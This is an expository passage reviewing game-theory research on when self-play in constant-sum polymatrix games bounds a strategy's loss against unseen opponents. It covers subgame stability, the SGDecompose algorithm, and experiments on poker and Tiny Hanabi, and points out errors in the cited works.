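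Recognising a CSP game takes some work, because the players' total payoff must be the same for every combination of actions, and twenty players with two actions each have more than a million combinations. Cai and colleagues instead check whether a single player can change the total by switching from one action to another. The change depends only on that player's own pairwise games, so a small linear program can find its largest possible value. The game is constant-sum if that value is 0 for every player and every pair of actions.

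### Sequential and anonymous games

So far, each player has made a single choice. In a Markov game, players' actions affect both their payoffs in the current state and which state comes next. Kalogiannis and Panageas (2023), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games*, showed that the marginal strategies of an ε-CCE still form an nε-Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold. The payoffs in every state must form a zero-sum polymatrix game, and in each state only one player's action may affect which state comes next. That player can differ from state to state.

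Their counterexample shows what can go wrong when two players share control. Each of them chooses twice between a greedy action that earns 1/20 and a cautious one that earns nothing. If both are greedy the first time, the game moves to a bad state, where each loses ½ instead of choosing again. A third player makes no choices and receives the negative of their combined payoff. If exactly one of the two is greedy each time, and each is equally likely to be the greedy one, their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). Each then earns an average of 1/20 over the two choices.

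If the two players randomise separately with the same probabilities, they are both greedy a quarter of the time, and each loses 13/160 on average. Either could get 0 by always being cautious, so the marginal strategies do not form an equilibrium. Although the payoffs in each state come from interactions between pairs of players, the third player's overall payoff depends on whether the other two are greedy together.

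Park and colleagues worked out how far this structure extends. It still holds if chance picks which player's action decides the next state, as long as that player has links to all the others. In games with no fixed end, a player might want a strategy that depends only on the current state, not on how many rounds have passed. Computing even an approximate CCE in such strategies is PPAD-hard if the network contains a triangle or a chain of three links. The exceptions are star networks, in which the only links are between one central player and everyone else. In a star, fictitious play converges to such an equilibrium. In other networks, efficient methods exist if strategies can change over time.

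*Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (Kara and Başar, 2025) presents a faster way to learn in anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are. Each player tracks these counts instead of each opponent's choices. With five players and three actions, this cuts a player's payoff table from 243 entries to 45. In an anonymous polymatrix game, the players make exactly the same choices as in ordinary fictitious play, so the method converges whenever fictitious play does, including in every zero-sum game of this kind.

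The new method was tested on a four-player version of rock-paper-scissors, in which everyone plays one action against all three others and random noise disturbs the payoffs. The players had to learn the payoffs during play. The method came close to the game's only equilibrium, in which everyone chooses each action with probability 1/3, and did so faster than two existing methods.

### Convergence without safety

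The learned strategy is also safe in four-player rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses each action with probability 1/3 earns exactly 0 on average in every pairwise game, whatever the opponents do, even if they coordinate. The other two games satisfy the same convergence theorem, but their equilibrium strategies guarantee much less.

| Game | Nash strategy | Payoff in equilibrium | Guaranteed payoff |
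|---|---|---|---|
| **Three players in a row, player c** | always heads | between 0 and 1 | −1 |
| **Three-way matching pennies** | always heads | 0 | −2 |
| **Three-way matching pennies** | fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| **Four-player rock-paper-scissors** | 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |

The two rows for three-way matching pennies matter most for self-play. The theorem guarantees that the average strategies will approach the set of equilibria, but not which equilibrium. An agent whose training ended with everyone showing heads would have a deviation gain of 0, and so would one whose training ended with everyone flipping fair coins. But the agent that always shows heads could lose 2 a game to two strangers, even if they had also trained by self-play, while the agent that flips a fair coin could not lose anything on average.

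MacQueen and Wright therefore conclude that Nash strategies in CSP games carry no guarantee about vulnerability. However, players using the safe strategies in the table are in equilibrium in every pairwise game as well as in the whole game, because two fair coins are an equilibrium of matching pennies and choosing evenly is an equilibrium of two-player rock-paper-scissors. MacQueen and Wright call this property subgame stability, and their bound on vulnerability depends on it.

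## When does a polymatrix decomposition bound the loss against unseen opponents?

Self-play can learn an unsafe Nash strategy even in a constant-sum polymatrix (CSP) game. MacQueen and Wright proved that the loss is limited if the game is subgame stable, meaning that every equilibrium of the game is nearly an equilibrium of each pairwise game. Unseen opponents can then only slightly reduce the payoff of a strategy learned by self-play. A weaker guarantee holds for games that are only close to a CSP game.

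### The Offense-Defense game

MacQueen and Wright illustrate the danger with a three-player game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. The stake is a positive number β.

- Player 0 loses β to each player who attacks it while it relaxes. If it defends, it loses nothing.
- If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 is attacking player 0, player 1 wins β from player 2, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. If they attack each other, or both attack player 0, neither wins anything from the other.

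Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everyone gets 0. Player 0 has no reason to defend, because nobody is attacking it. If player 1 attacks player 0 instead, it wins β from player 0 but loses β to player 2, so it still gets 0. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

| What happens | Player 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium: 1 and 2 attack each other** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
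| **Player 1 switches to attacking 0** | −β | 0 | β |
| **Both switch to attacking 0** | −2β | β | β |

If both opponents switch, player 0 loses 2β, its worst payoff in the game. During training, each opponent avoided attacking only because the other would have punished it, and that threat disappears when both attack player 0.

Player 0 could also have learned to defend, which is never worse than relaxing and makes it completely safe. A single attack during training would have given it a reason to defend. But if nobody attacked, relaxing caused no regret, so a no-regret rule need not correct it.

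*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an even smaller game with the same weakness. Player i can attack player j, who can stay or leave. If i attacks, it always loses 1 to a third player, k, and it wins 1 from j if j stays. If i does not attack, everyone gets 0. When j stays, i gets 0 whether or not it attacks, so it can take 1 from j without lowering its own payoff.

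### Subgame stability and the bound

In both games, the harmful opponent is indifferent overall but has something to gain in its pairwise game against the victim. MacQueen and Wright measure that temptation. A profile s is γ-subgame stable if, for every two linked players i and j and every action a of player i,

uᵢⱼ(a, sⱼ) − uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ γ,

where uᵢⱼ is i's payoff in its pairwise game with j. In other words, no player could gain more than γ in any one pairwise game by switching, ignoring all its other pairwise games. A polymatrix game is (ε, γ)-subgame stable if every ε-Nash equilibrium of the whole game is γ-subgame stable.

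In the Offense-Defense equilibrium above, players 1 and 2 could each gain β by deviating in their pairwise game with player 0. No equilibrium of the game allows a larger gain from deviating in a pairwise game, so the game is (0, β)-subgame stable.

The theorem for exact CSP games is that if the game is (0, γ)-subgame stable, the marginal strategy that player i takes from any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) has vulnerability at most |Eᵢ|γ, where |Eᵢ| is the number of pairwise games that player i plays. The proof assumes that the two players' payoffs in every pairwise game sum to a constant. Any exact CSP game can be rewritten this way using the method of Cai and colleagues, and γ then refers to the rewritten pairwise games.

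1. In a CSP game, the marginal strategies of a CCE form a Nash equilibrium s. By subgame stability, each pair (sᵢ, sⱼ) is a γ-Nash equilibrium of its pairwise game.
2. If the opponents change to other strategies s′, player i gets the sum of uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, s′ⱼ) over its opponents. Each term depends on only one opponent. The opponents therefore do the most damage when each one minimises its own term, and they don't need to coordinate.
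3. In a constant-sum pairwise game, whatever i loses when j switches, j gains. Since j can gain at most γ there, i loses at most γ in each pairwise game and |Eᵢ|γ in total.

Step 3 applies the step of the two-player proof that failed with three players, but to one pair of players at a time. In Offense-Defense, player 0 plays two pairwise games and γ = β, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly how much player 0 can lose.

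The proof also shows that in a CSP game with constant-sum pairs, player i's vulnerability exactly equals the sum of its opponents' possible gains in their pairwise games with i. The theorem replaces each gain with γ, the largest temptation anywhere in the game, so its bound can be higher than the exact value. The next table applies the exact formula and the bound to games from this section and the last one. MacQueen and Wright calculate only the first row.

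| Game and strategy | Pairwise games | γ | Bound | Actual vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offense-Defense, player 0 relaxes** | 2 | β | 2β | 2β |
| **Li and Huang's game, j stays** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Three players in a row, c shows heads and b tails** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Three-way matching pennies, everyone shows heads** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Four-player rock-paper-scissors, 1/3 each** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

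In three-way matching pennies, each player is already losing one of its two pairwise games and winning the other. Only the opponent it is beating can do better against it, so its vulnerability is half the bound.

*Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, shows that subgame stability also limits how much equilibrium payoffs can differ. In a (0, γ)-subgame stable CSP game, player i's payoff in every equilibrium is within |Eᵢ|γ of the sum of the values of i's pairwise games, so if γ is 0, the payoff is unique again.

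Subgame stability also makes equilibria roughly interchangeable. If the players take their strategies from different equilibria, each strategy is at most 2γ exploitable in each pairwise game, so no player can gain more than 4γ per pairwise game by switching. MacQueen gives the limit as γ, but this relies on the false lemma that strategies from different ε-Nash equilibria always combine into another ε-Nash equilibrium. In the earlier game, Row 1 always gives the row player 0 and Row 2 gives −ε or −2ε. Row 2 is part of an ε-Nash equilibrium and Column 2 is part of an exact one, but when they are played together, the row player can gain 2ε by switching to Row 1.

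### Games that are only close to a CSP game

Few games are exactly CSP. MacQueen and Wright therefore call a game G δ-CSP if some CSP game Ǧ with the same players and actions matches it to within δ. This means that, for every player i and every combination of actions ρ,

|uᵢ(ρ) − ǔᵢ(ρ)| ≤ δ,

where ǔᵢ is i's payoff in Ǧ. Self-play takes place in G, but the guarantee comes from Ǧ, so the proof has to carry the learned strategies from one game to the other.

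1. Let μ be a CCE of G. No player can gain in G by committing to a fixed action. Replacing G's payoffs with those of Ǧ changes each side of that comparison by at most δ, so no player can gain more than 2δ in Ǧ. In Ǧ, μ is therefore a 2δ-CCE.
2. In a CSP game with n players, the marginal strategies of an ε-CCE form an nε-Nash equilibrium. The learned profile is therefore a 2nδ-Nash equilibrium of Ǧ.
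3. Suppose that Ǧ is (2nδ, γ)-subgame stable. By the earlier argument, player i can lose at most |Eᵢ|γ in Ǧ when the opponents change.
4. Vulnerability is the difference between two payoffs. Going back to G changes each of them by at most δ, which adds 2δ.

A player has at most n − 1 opponents, so

vulnerability ≤ |Eᵢ|γ + 2δ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

Steps 1 and 2 also show that self-play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in a game that is nearly CSP. Going back to G adds another 2δ to the approximation error, so the marginal strategies form a 2(n + 1)δ-Nash equilibrium of G.

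Step 3 requires all 2nδ-Nash equilibria of Ǧ to be subgame stable, not just the exact equilibria, because the learned strategies may be any of them. With three players and δ = 0.05, the condition covers every profile in which no player can gain more than 0.3 by changing strategy alone. A worse fit therefore raises the bound both by increasing 2δ and by enlarging the set of profiles that γ has to cover.

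For example, suppose three players each choose to attack or hold, using the same action against both opponents. In each pairwise game, if one player attacks and the other holds, the attacker wins 1 from the holder. Otherwise both get 0. Attacking earns exactly 1 more than holding in each pairwise game, whatever the opponent does. A player who holds with probability h could therefore gain h in each pairwise game, or 2h overall, by always attacking. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, h is at most ε/2, so γ is ε/2.

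The theorem also applies to any three-player game whose payoffs are within δ of these, even if one player's choice affects the payoffs between the other two. The condition uses ε = 6δ, so γ = 3δ and the bound is 2 × 3δ + 2δ = 8δ. If δ is 0.05, a self-trained agent can lose at most 0.4 in a game with payoffs from about −2 to 2. Always attacking is still every player's best choice in such a game, so self-play learns it, and the agent's loss is at most 2δ = 0.1. The bound is therefore useful here, but it overstates the risk at least fourfold.

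The theorem also assumes that self-play has reached an exact CCE, which no finite training run is guaranteed to reach. If self-play has reached only an ε-CCE, the same steps work with 2δ + ε in place of 2δ in step 1. Ǧ must then be subgame stable at all its n(2δ + ε)-Nash equilibria.

### Finding δ and γ with linear programs

MacQueen and Wright find the smallest possible δ with a linear program. Its variables are the payoffs ǔᵢⱼ of every pairwise game, a constant cᵢⱼ for each pair, and δ itself:

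minimise δ, subject to

- −δ ≤ uᵢ(ρ) − [sum of ǔᵢⱼ(ρᵢ, ρⱼ) over i's opponents j] ≤ δ, for every player i and every combination of actions ρ;
- ǔᵢⱼ(ρᵢ, ρⱼ) + ǔⱼᵢ(ρⱼ, ρᵢ) = cᵢⱼ, for every pair of players and every pair of their actions.

Three players with ten actions each have 1,000 combinations of actions, so the program has 6,000 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily. But the program finds only the closest CSP game, and a game that fits slightly worse but is much more subgame stable could give a tighter bound on vulnerability.

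For an exact CSP game, γ can be found by solving a series of linear programs, without checking every equilibrium. For each pairwise game, each player i in it and each action a of i, one program maximizes, over all CCEs μ of the whole game, how much i would gain in that pairwise game alone by always playing a. The largest result is γ. With three players and ten actions each, this takes 60 programs. The programs search over CCEs because the conditions for a CCE are linear in μ, and in a CSP game the marginal strategies of every CCE form a Nash equilibrium.

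MacQueen and Wright present the result as the exact γ, but it can be too high. The programs compare i's deviation with its pairwise payoff under μ, in which the players' actions may still be correlated. Suppose three players play rock-paper-scissors against each other, and μ picks one of three combinations with equal probability:

| Player a | Player b | Player c |
|---|---|---|
| rock | paper | scissors |
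| paper | scissors | rock |
| scissors | rock | paper |

Player b always beats a, c always beats b, and a always beats c. Everyone gets 0 overall, and no fixed action would do better, so μ is a CCE. In the pairwise game with b, however, a gets −1 and could get 0 with a fixed action, so the programs return a γ of at least 1. The true γ is 0, because in the game's only Nash equilibrium everyone chooses evenly among the actions and no player can gain by deviating in any pairwise game. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so the programs never underestimate γ, and their bound is still valid, though pessimistic.

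The published programs also cover only exact equilibria, but the theorem for δ-CSP games needs a γ that holds for all 2nδ-Nash equilibria. Relaxing the CCE conditions so that each player can gain up to 2nδ by deviating, instead of 0, would fix this, though it may again overestimate γ.

A sequential game such as poker has too many complete plans for these programs to list. MacQueen and Wright therefore define a version of polymatrix games in which every pairwise game keeps the original sequence of moves, and chance makes the other players' decisions. The bounds carry over as long as no player forgets what it knew earlier.

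They also propose a much smaller program for finding δ when every move is public, with one set of constraints for each way the game can end. This program is flawed, because it returns δ = 0 for every constant-sum game of this kind. At any single ending, payments between one player and each of the others can always reproduce the result. But in a polymatrix game, each pairwise payment must also be independent of what the remaining players did.

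### When the opponents also learned by self-play

The bounds so far hold against any opponents. MacQueen and Wright's second theorem gives the same bound, (n − 1)γ + 2δ, under weaker conditions when the opponents also trained by self-play.

- The CSP game Ǧ has to match G to within δ only in match-ups of learned strategies, where each player may bring a strategy from a different run. The agent's own training profile must be among them, which is automatic if everyone uses the same algorithm.
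- The pairwise gains have to be at most γ only at the profiles that the agent's own algorithm can learn, not at every approximate equilibrium of Ǧ.

The proof is nearly the same, except that in step 2 each opponent picks the most harmful of its learnable strategies, and in step 3 that strategy gains the opponent at most γ.

The weaker conditions help because they exclude the strictly dominated (always inferior) strategies that no-regret learners almost stop using. CFR also almost stops taking dominated actions at individual decisions. The part of the game that remains may be much closer to a CSP game than the whole game is.

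MacQueen and Wright's example is a card game called Bad Card. A dealer, who always gets 0, gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good cards. The player with the bad card can call or fold, and if that player folds, everyone gets 0. If that player calls, each of the other two can call or fold. The player with the bad card wins only if both others fold. The table gives player 0's payoff when player 0 calls with the bad card.

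| | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 calls** | −β | −β |
| **Player 1 folds** | −β | β |

In a polymatrix game, the effect of player 1's fold on player 0's payoff could not depend on what player 2 does. Here, the fold adds nothing to player 0's payoff if player 2 calls and 2β if player 2 folds. Every polymatrix game therefore gets at least one of these four payoffs wrong by β/2 or more.

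Folding a good card is a dominated action, because a player with a good card always does better by calling. MacQueen and Wright state that the game becomes exactly CSP once these folds are removed, but a second round of removal is necessary. While players may still call with the bad card, the effect of a call on the others depends on whether the caller has the bad card, so the payoffs still don't split into pairs. But if players with good cards always call, a player who calls with the bad card always loses β, so that call is now dominated too. CFR almost stops taking actions that become dominated after earlier removals. In the remaining game, everyone with a bad card folds and all payoffs are 0, so the game is trivially CSP.

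MacQueen's thesis also gives a linear program for this setting, which takes a finite list of learned profiles and finds the CSP game that minimizes (n − 1)γ + 2δ. The program needs the payoffs of every match-up between the listed strategies, which for ten runs of a three-player game means 1,000 match-ups. But anyone who has those payoffs can compute the vulnerability within the list directly, without a theorem. Small values of δ and γ then mainly help explain why the strategies are safe. These values would provide new information if someone proved that they hold for every strategy the algorithm can learn, as the dominance argument does for Bad Card.

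### Games that are strategically equivalent to a CSP game

Some games are far from CSP but give every player the same incentives as a CSP game. In the main case that MacQueen considers, player i's payoff is

uᵢ(ρ) = λᵢ u′ᵢ(ρ) + tᵢ(ρ₋ᵢ),

where u′ᵢ is i's payoff in the CSP game, λᵢ is a positive number and tᵢ depends only on what the other players do. Player i cannot influence tᵢ, so the extra term never affects its choice. Every gain from deviating is λᵢ times as large as in the CSP game. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibria and the same CCEs, and self-play still finds Nash equilibria. If the equivalent game is only δ-CSP, player i's deviation gain is at most 2(n + 1)δλᵢ.

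The bound on vulnerability does not carry over, as MacQueen shows with a two-player example. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −c, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1 − c, −1 | −1, 1 |

This game is zero-sum except for the −c, which lowers the row player's payoff by c whenever the column player chooses Left. (Top, Right) is an equilibrium with or without the −c. The row player's equilibrium strategy has no vulnerability in the zero-sum game, but in the modified game the column player can switch to Left without lowering its own payoff and reduce the row player's payoff by c, which can be arbitrarily large. A player's incentives depend only on how the payoffs of its own actions compare, but its safety also depends on how much others can lower its payoff whatever it does.

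### How much the bound tells us

The bound for unrestricted opponents also holds if they collude, since their worst attack on a fixed agent needs no randomising.

Collusion does matter in the theorem about self-taught opponents. Suppose that everyone in the majority vote game has learned to toss a fair coin. There is then only one possible match-up, and everyone gets 0 on average in it. A polymatrix game with all payoffs 0 matches this exactly, so the theorem gives a vulnerability of 0. But if the two opponents use the same coin toss, the agent loses ½ on average, although each opponent still chooses 0 half the time.

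In a δ-CSP game, losing the correlation with its training partners can lower the agent's payoff by up to a further 2(n − 1)δ. With this added to the bound, the agent's payoff can fall below its training payoff by at most (n − 1)γ + 2nδ. MacQueen and Wright do not state this sum, but it follows from the steps of their proof.

A player can have low vulnerability and still have a poor training payoff. In the game with three players in a row, player a loses 1 every round in the equilibrium in which b shows tails. No opponent can make a lose more than that, so a's vulnerability is 0.

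The size of δ also matters, because every game is δ-CSP for a large enough δ. A constant game can approximate any game G by always paying each player the midpoint between its highest and lowest payoffs in G. This constant game is CSP, and nobody can gain anything in it, so γ is 0. Its δ is half the widest payoff range of any player, so the bound is that whole range. An agent cannot lose more than that, so a decomposition is informative only if (n − 1)γ + 2δ is smaller than this range. For example, MacQueen and Wright describe Bad Card as a β-CSP game, but the payoffs in the table above run from −β to β, so a bound of 2β rules out nothing.

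In the majority vote game, no decomposition does better than a constant game. Payoffs run from −1 to ½, so a constant payoff of −¼ fits to within ¾. Any CSP game can be averaged over all the ways of renaming the players and swapping the labels 0 and 1. These changes leave the majority vote game the same, so the averaged game fits it at least as well as the original CSP game did. Each pairwise game in the average is symmetric in the players and in the labels, so its two players always get equal payoffs. Those payoffs add up to a constant, so they are the same whatever the players choose. The averaged game is therefore constant, so neither its δ nor the original's can be below ¾.

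The bound for the majority vote game is thus at least 1.5, the whole payoff range, although the vulnerability of its equilibrium strategies is only 1 or ½. Considering only self-taught opponents doesn't lower the bound if some training runs settle on 0 and others on 1, because their match-ups then include every combination of choices. Ge and colleagues found that all the self-play methods they tested on this game had a significant probability of settling on always choosing the first option. This strategy loses on average even to two opponents who each choose the second option with probability 0.51.

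### Safe games that do not meet the conditions

These conditions are sufficient for a bound, but MacQueen notes that self-play may also be sure to do well in games that are not close to a subgame stable CSP game. The thesis defines a broader class of multiplayer minimax games. In these games, if every opponent plays a best response to an equilibrium, the opponents together also minimize the agent's payoff given its strategy. Every player's equilibrium payoff is then its maxmin payoff, as in a two-player zero-sum game. CSP games with γ = 0 belong to this class.

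The prisoner's dilemma also belongs to it, though it is far from constant-sum. Two players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so agents trained by self-play learn to defect and earn 0. An unseen opponent can only leave that payoff at 0 or raise it to 2, so the vulnerability is 0.

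But the two players' payoffs add up to 2 when both cooperate and to 0 when both defect, so any constant-sum game must differ from at least one of the payoffs by ½ or more. The bound is therefore at least 1. A large δ shows only that this method of proof gives a weak guarantee, not that the agent is in danger.

Subgame stability has no simple known cause either. MacQueen proposes alignment as a cause, meaning that a player's gain from switching is roughly proportional across all its pairwise games. But opponents choose their actions independently, so exact alignment is possible only if each player's gains from switching do not depend on what its opponents do. The game of attacking and holding meets this condition, but four-player rock-paper-scissors does not, even though its equilibrium strategy is perfectly safe.

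Li and Huang proved a bound on increases in deviation gain that doesn't require polymatrix structure, for agents that refine a precomputed strategy during play. After each refinement, the agent calculates an upper bound on how much the largest deviation gain of any player could have risen, and keeps the old strategy if the bound is too high. In three-player Leduc poker, this check rejected every harmful update and accepted 86% of the standard ones. However, Li and Huang point out that deviation gain is not the same as vulnerability, so a strategy can pass the check and still lose badly to two unseen opponents.

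## Has the condition been found in real games?

The bound on vulnerability is useful only if δ and γ are both small. δ is the distance to the nearest CSP game, and γ is the most a player could gain by deviating in a single pairwise game. In the poker and bidding games that researchers have measured, δ is large when all possible strategies are included. But MacQueen and Wright found that both were small in Leduc poker when they considered only strategies learned by self-play, and MacQueen found the same in Kuhn poker.

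### Whole games are far from CSP

Three-player Kuhn poker has only four cards and one-chip bets. Each player still has 65,536 pure strategies, so the linear program for δ would need more than 800 trillion constraints. MacQueen instead used four combinations of strategies to find a lower bound on δ. Player 1 always bets, and the table shows player 1's payoff.

| | Player 3 always folds | Player 3 calls only if player 2 does |
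|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 folds** | 2 | 2 |
| **Player 2 calls** | 0.5 | 0 |

If both opponents fold, player 1 wins their two chips. If only player 2 calls, player 1 is equally likely to win 3 and to lose 2. If both call, player 1 wins 4 a third of the time and otherwise loses 2. A call by player 2 therefore costs player 1 either 1.5 or 2 chips, depending on player 3. In a polymatrix game the cost would be the same in both columns, so any such game must get at least one of the four payoffs wrong by 0.125 or more. (The thesis gives 1 instead of 2 in the top row, but the error cancels out.)

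Li and Huang applied the same method to player 3's payoffs and found a much higher limit. In their example, when player 2 changes strategy, player 3's payoff either falls by 3.08 chips or rises by 0.92, depending on which of two strategies player 1 uses. These effects differ by 4 chips, so δ is at least 1, and the bound on vulnerability is at least 2 chips. Because nobody can lose more than 2 chips in a hand and players roughly break even in equilibrium, the bound gives almost no protection against arbitrary opponents.

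They also measured Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for a series of prizes. The highest bid wins the prize, but nobody wins it if the highest bids tie. A player's payoff is its winnings minus half of the other two players' combined winnings.

| Game with three players | Smallest possible δ | As a share of the largest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Kuhn poker** | at least 1 | at least 25% |
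| **Goofspiel, 3 prizes, hidden bids** | 2.5 | 50% |
| **Goofspiel, 4 prizes, hidden bids** | 4.625 | 51% |
| **Goofspiel, 3 prizes, bids revealed after each round** | at least 3 | at least 50% |
| **Card game with separate side bets** | 0 | 0% |

In the three-prize game with hidden bids, the prizes are worth 6 in total, so no payoff can be below −3. An agent that earns 0 in equilibrium can therefore lose at most 3, while the bound is at least 5.

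In the CSP card game in the last row, each player gets a card and either bets or checks, and then each pair of players compares cards and settles its own side bet. Dealing all the cards from one deck makes no difference, because chance affects each pair's average payoff in the same way whatever the third player does. A shared pot that depends on who has bet breaks the CSP structure. In a similar game, Li and Huang added a pot in which the bettor with the highest card collects ½ from every other bettor. This raised δ from 0 to 1/16, and a pot half the size would raise it half as much. Ordinary poker has only shared pots of this kind.

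### How SGDecompose works

A game that is far from CSP overall may still be close to it among the strategies that players actually use, as in Bad Card. MacQueen and Wright's algorithm SGDecompose searches for such cases. It takes the game and a list of strategy profiles from separate training runs. It first forms every possible match-up, drawing each player's strategy from any of the runs. Three players and 30 profiles give 30³ = 27,000 match-ups.

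The algorithm then builds a CSP game that imitates the real one in these match-ups. For each pair of players, the fitted game has a constant and one adjustable payoff for each way the real game can end. One player gets the payoff and the other gets the constant minus that payoff, so every pairwise game is constant-sum from the start.

1. Set all the adjustable payoffs to 0.
2. In every pairwise game, compute a best response to each strategy on the list, using the current fitted payoffs.
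3. Take a batch of match-ups and calculate the fit loss, which is the average over the batch of the players' total error. If the true payoffs in a match-up are 0.03, −0.01 and −0.02 and the fitted ones are 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01, the error for that match-up is 0.02.
4. Calculate the stability loss. This adds up what players could gain in each pairwise game by switching from their learned strategies to the best responses from step 2, averaged over the training profiles. Switches that would lose money count as 0.
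5. Multiply the fit loss by a weight λ and the stability loss by 1 − λ, add them, and move all the payoffs a small step in the direction that reduces the sum fastest.
6. After going through all the batches, return to step 2, because the best responses may have changed along with the payoffs.

At the end, δ is the largest error in any player's payoff in any match-up, and γ is the largest gain available to any player in any pairwise game. The thesis calculates γ from the training profiles only, which is all the theorem requires. The pseudocode in the paper uses every match-up.

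SGDecompose's training lowers average losses, but the bound depends on the largest error and the largest gain. SGDecompose can therefore miss the decomposition with the tightest bound, though the bound it finds is still valid for the strategies on the list.

### Leduc and Kuhn poker

The three-player version of Leduc poker has eight cards, in four ranks and two suits. Each player puts in one chip and gets a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer reveals a public card and a second round follows. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second.

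MacQueen and Wright trained 900 strategy profiles with CFR+, each for 1,000 iterations, and divided them into 30 groups of 30. CFR+ contains no randomness, so they started each run with slightly different random regrets. They then ran SGDecompose once on each group, with equal weight on the two losses. MacQueen did the same for Kuhn poker, using ordinary CFR and 100,000 iterations.

| | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
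|---|---|---|
| **Information states, all players** | 48 | 25,800 |
| **Mean δ (range)** | 0.0037 (0.0026–0.0044) | 0.009 (0.006–0.021) |
| **Mean γ (range)** | 0.00015 (0.00006–0.00025) | 0.004 (0.003–0.009) |
| **Bound for the mean values** | 0.0077 | 0.026 |
| **Bound divided by measured vulnerability, mean (range)** | 1.40 (1.06–1.92) | 2.51 (1.89–3.05) |

With three players the bound is 2γ + 2δ, so the mean values for Leduc poker give

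2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026 chips per hand.

To measure vulnerability, they paired each learned strategy with every combination of opponents from its own group and recorded the largest drop from its payoff in the training profile. The ratios in the table imply a typical drop of about 0.01 chips in Leduc poker, or 1% of the chip that each player puts in before the cards are dealt, and about 0.0055 chips in Kuhn poker. For comparison, player B in Kuhn poker can take about 0.0104 chips from player A while everyone remains in equilibrium.

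The strategies in each group varied. The total variation distance between the two most different profiles in a group was 0.21 to 0.26 in Leduc poker and 0.29 to 0.39 in Kuhn poker. A distance of 0 means that hands end in the same ways with the same probabilities, and 1 means that the two profiles have no endings in common. The Leduc group with the most varied strategies also had the highest vulnerability, which suggests that a wider range of opponents would do more damage.

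The experiments also contradicted an older finding about CFR. Abou Risk and Szafron reported in 2010 that after 100 million iterations of CFR on three-player Leduc poker, a player could still gain 0.130 by deviating. In MacQueen and Wright's runs, no player could gain more than 0.013 after CFR+ or more than 0.017 after 10,000 iterations of CFR. Later experiments by Sychrovský and colleagues also support the newer result. MacQueen and Wright do not explain the difference, and the small δ does not explain it either, because a player who deviates can choose any strategy, including ones for which the fitted game may be badly wrong.

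### What the small values show

The clearest result is that an agent trained with CFR+ on Leduc poker has low measured vulnerability, losing very little when it meets two opponents from other CFR+ runs. This conclusion does not depend on SGDecompose.

It is harder to say whether the pairwise structure is the reason. The bound was above the measured vulnerability in every run, but the theorem guarantees that for any list of strategies. The runs could only test how tight the bound is, and 1.4 or 2.5 times the true value is fairly tight. However, a constant game (γ = 0) might have done nearly as well. Its bound is the widest range of any player's payoffs across the match-ups, which is small whenever those payoffs are close together, whether or not the game has any pairwise structure. In Kuhn poker, γ contributes only 0.0003 of the 0.0077, so the fit may well be nearly constant. MacQueen and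 Wright do not report how well a constant game fits the same match-ups, which would be the natural comparison.

They also fitted and tested each decomposition on the same match-ups. A game with an adjustable payoff for every ending is flexible enough that it may fit the 27,000 match-ups without fitting new ones. The similar results across 30 groups are reassuring, but it would have been better to fit a game to one group and test it on another.

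The opponents were also an easy test, because they came from the same algorithm as the agent, with the same settings and almost the same starting point. The theorem allows each player to use a different algorithm, but neither experiment mixed CFR with CFR+ or with a neural network. The experiments included no human players and no opponents trained to attack the agent. Both games are also tiny compared with the poker that people play.

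No one appears to have published a later test of the condition near learned strategies in any game. Li and Huang's 2026 measurements come closest, but they cover whole games and do not include γ.

### Tiny Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright also tried a game in which self-play does badly with strangers. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give one another hints. In their three-player miniature, Tiny Hanabi, chance deals hand A or hand B with equal probability. Only player 1 sees the hand, and then gives one of two signals. Players 2 and 3 each choose a or b. Everyone gets 1 if both choices match the hand and 0 otherwise.

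Either signal can stand for either hand, so there are two equally good conventions. Across 30 runs of CFR, some learned one convention and some the other. Players always win if they share a convention and always lose if even one uses the other. The vulnerability was therefore about 1, the whole payoff. If both conventions were equally common, three players from separate runs would all agree a quarter of the time.

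The decomposition gave δ = 0.5 and γ ≈ 0, so the bound was also about 1. The body of the paper states that both δ and γ were much higher than in poker, but the appendix shows that this is true only of δ. A small γ is informative only when δ is also small. Here, every player in the fitted game received 0.5 whatever happened, so γ is about 0 even though the real agents fail completely.

No constant-sum game could have fitted Tiny Hanabi better. The three players' payoffs add up to either 3 or 0, so any fixed total must be off by at least 1.5 for one of these, or 0.5 per player. Tiny Hanabi therefore confirms that a fully cooperative game is far from constant-sum, but it does not test whether pairwise structure matters.

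The bound also had to be large, because by the theorem it can never be smaller than the vulnerability. A more useful control would be a constant-sum game in which separately trained agents hurt each other, such as the majority vote game.

### The conjecture about Texas hold'em

Programs trained by regret-based self-play, most famously Pluribus, have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold'em, but no theorem explains why. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players, both professionals and self-trained programs, use only part of the game's strategy space, and that this part is close to a subgame stable CSP game. The results on Leduc and Kuhn poker are consistent with this conjecture but cannot settle it, because hold'em has more players, many more situations and much deeper betting.

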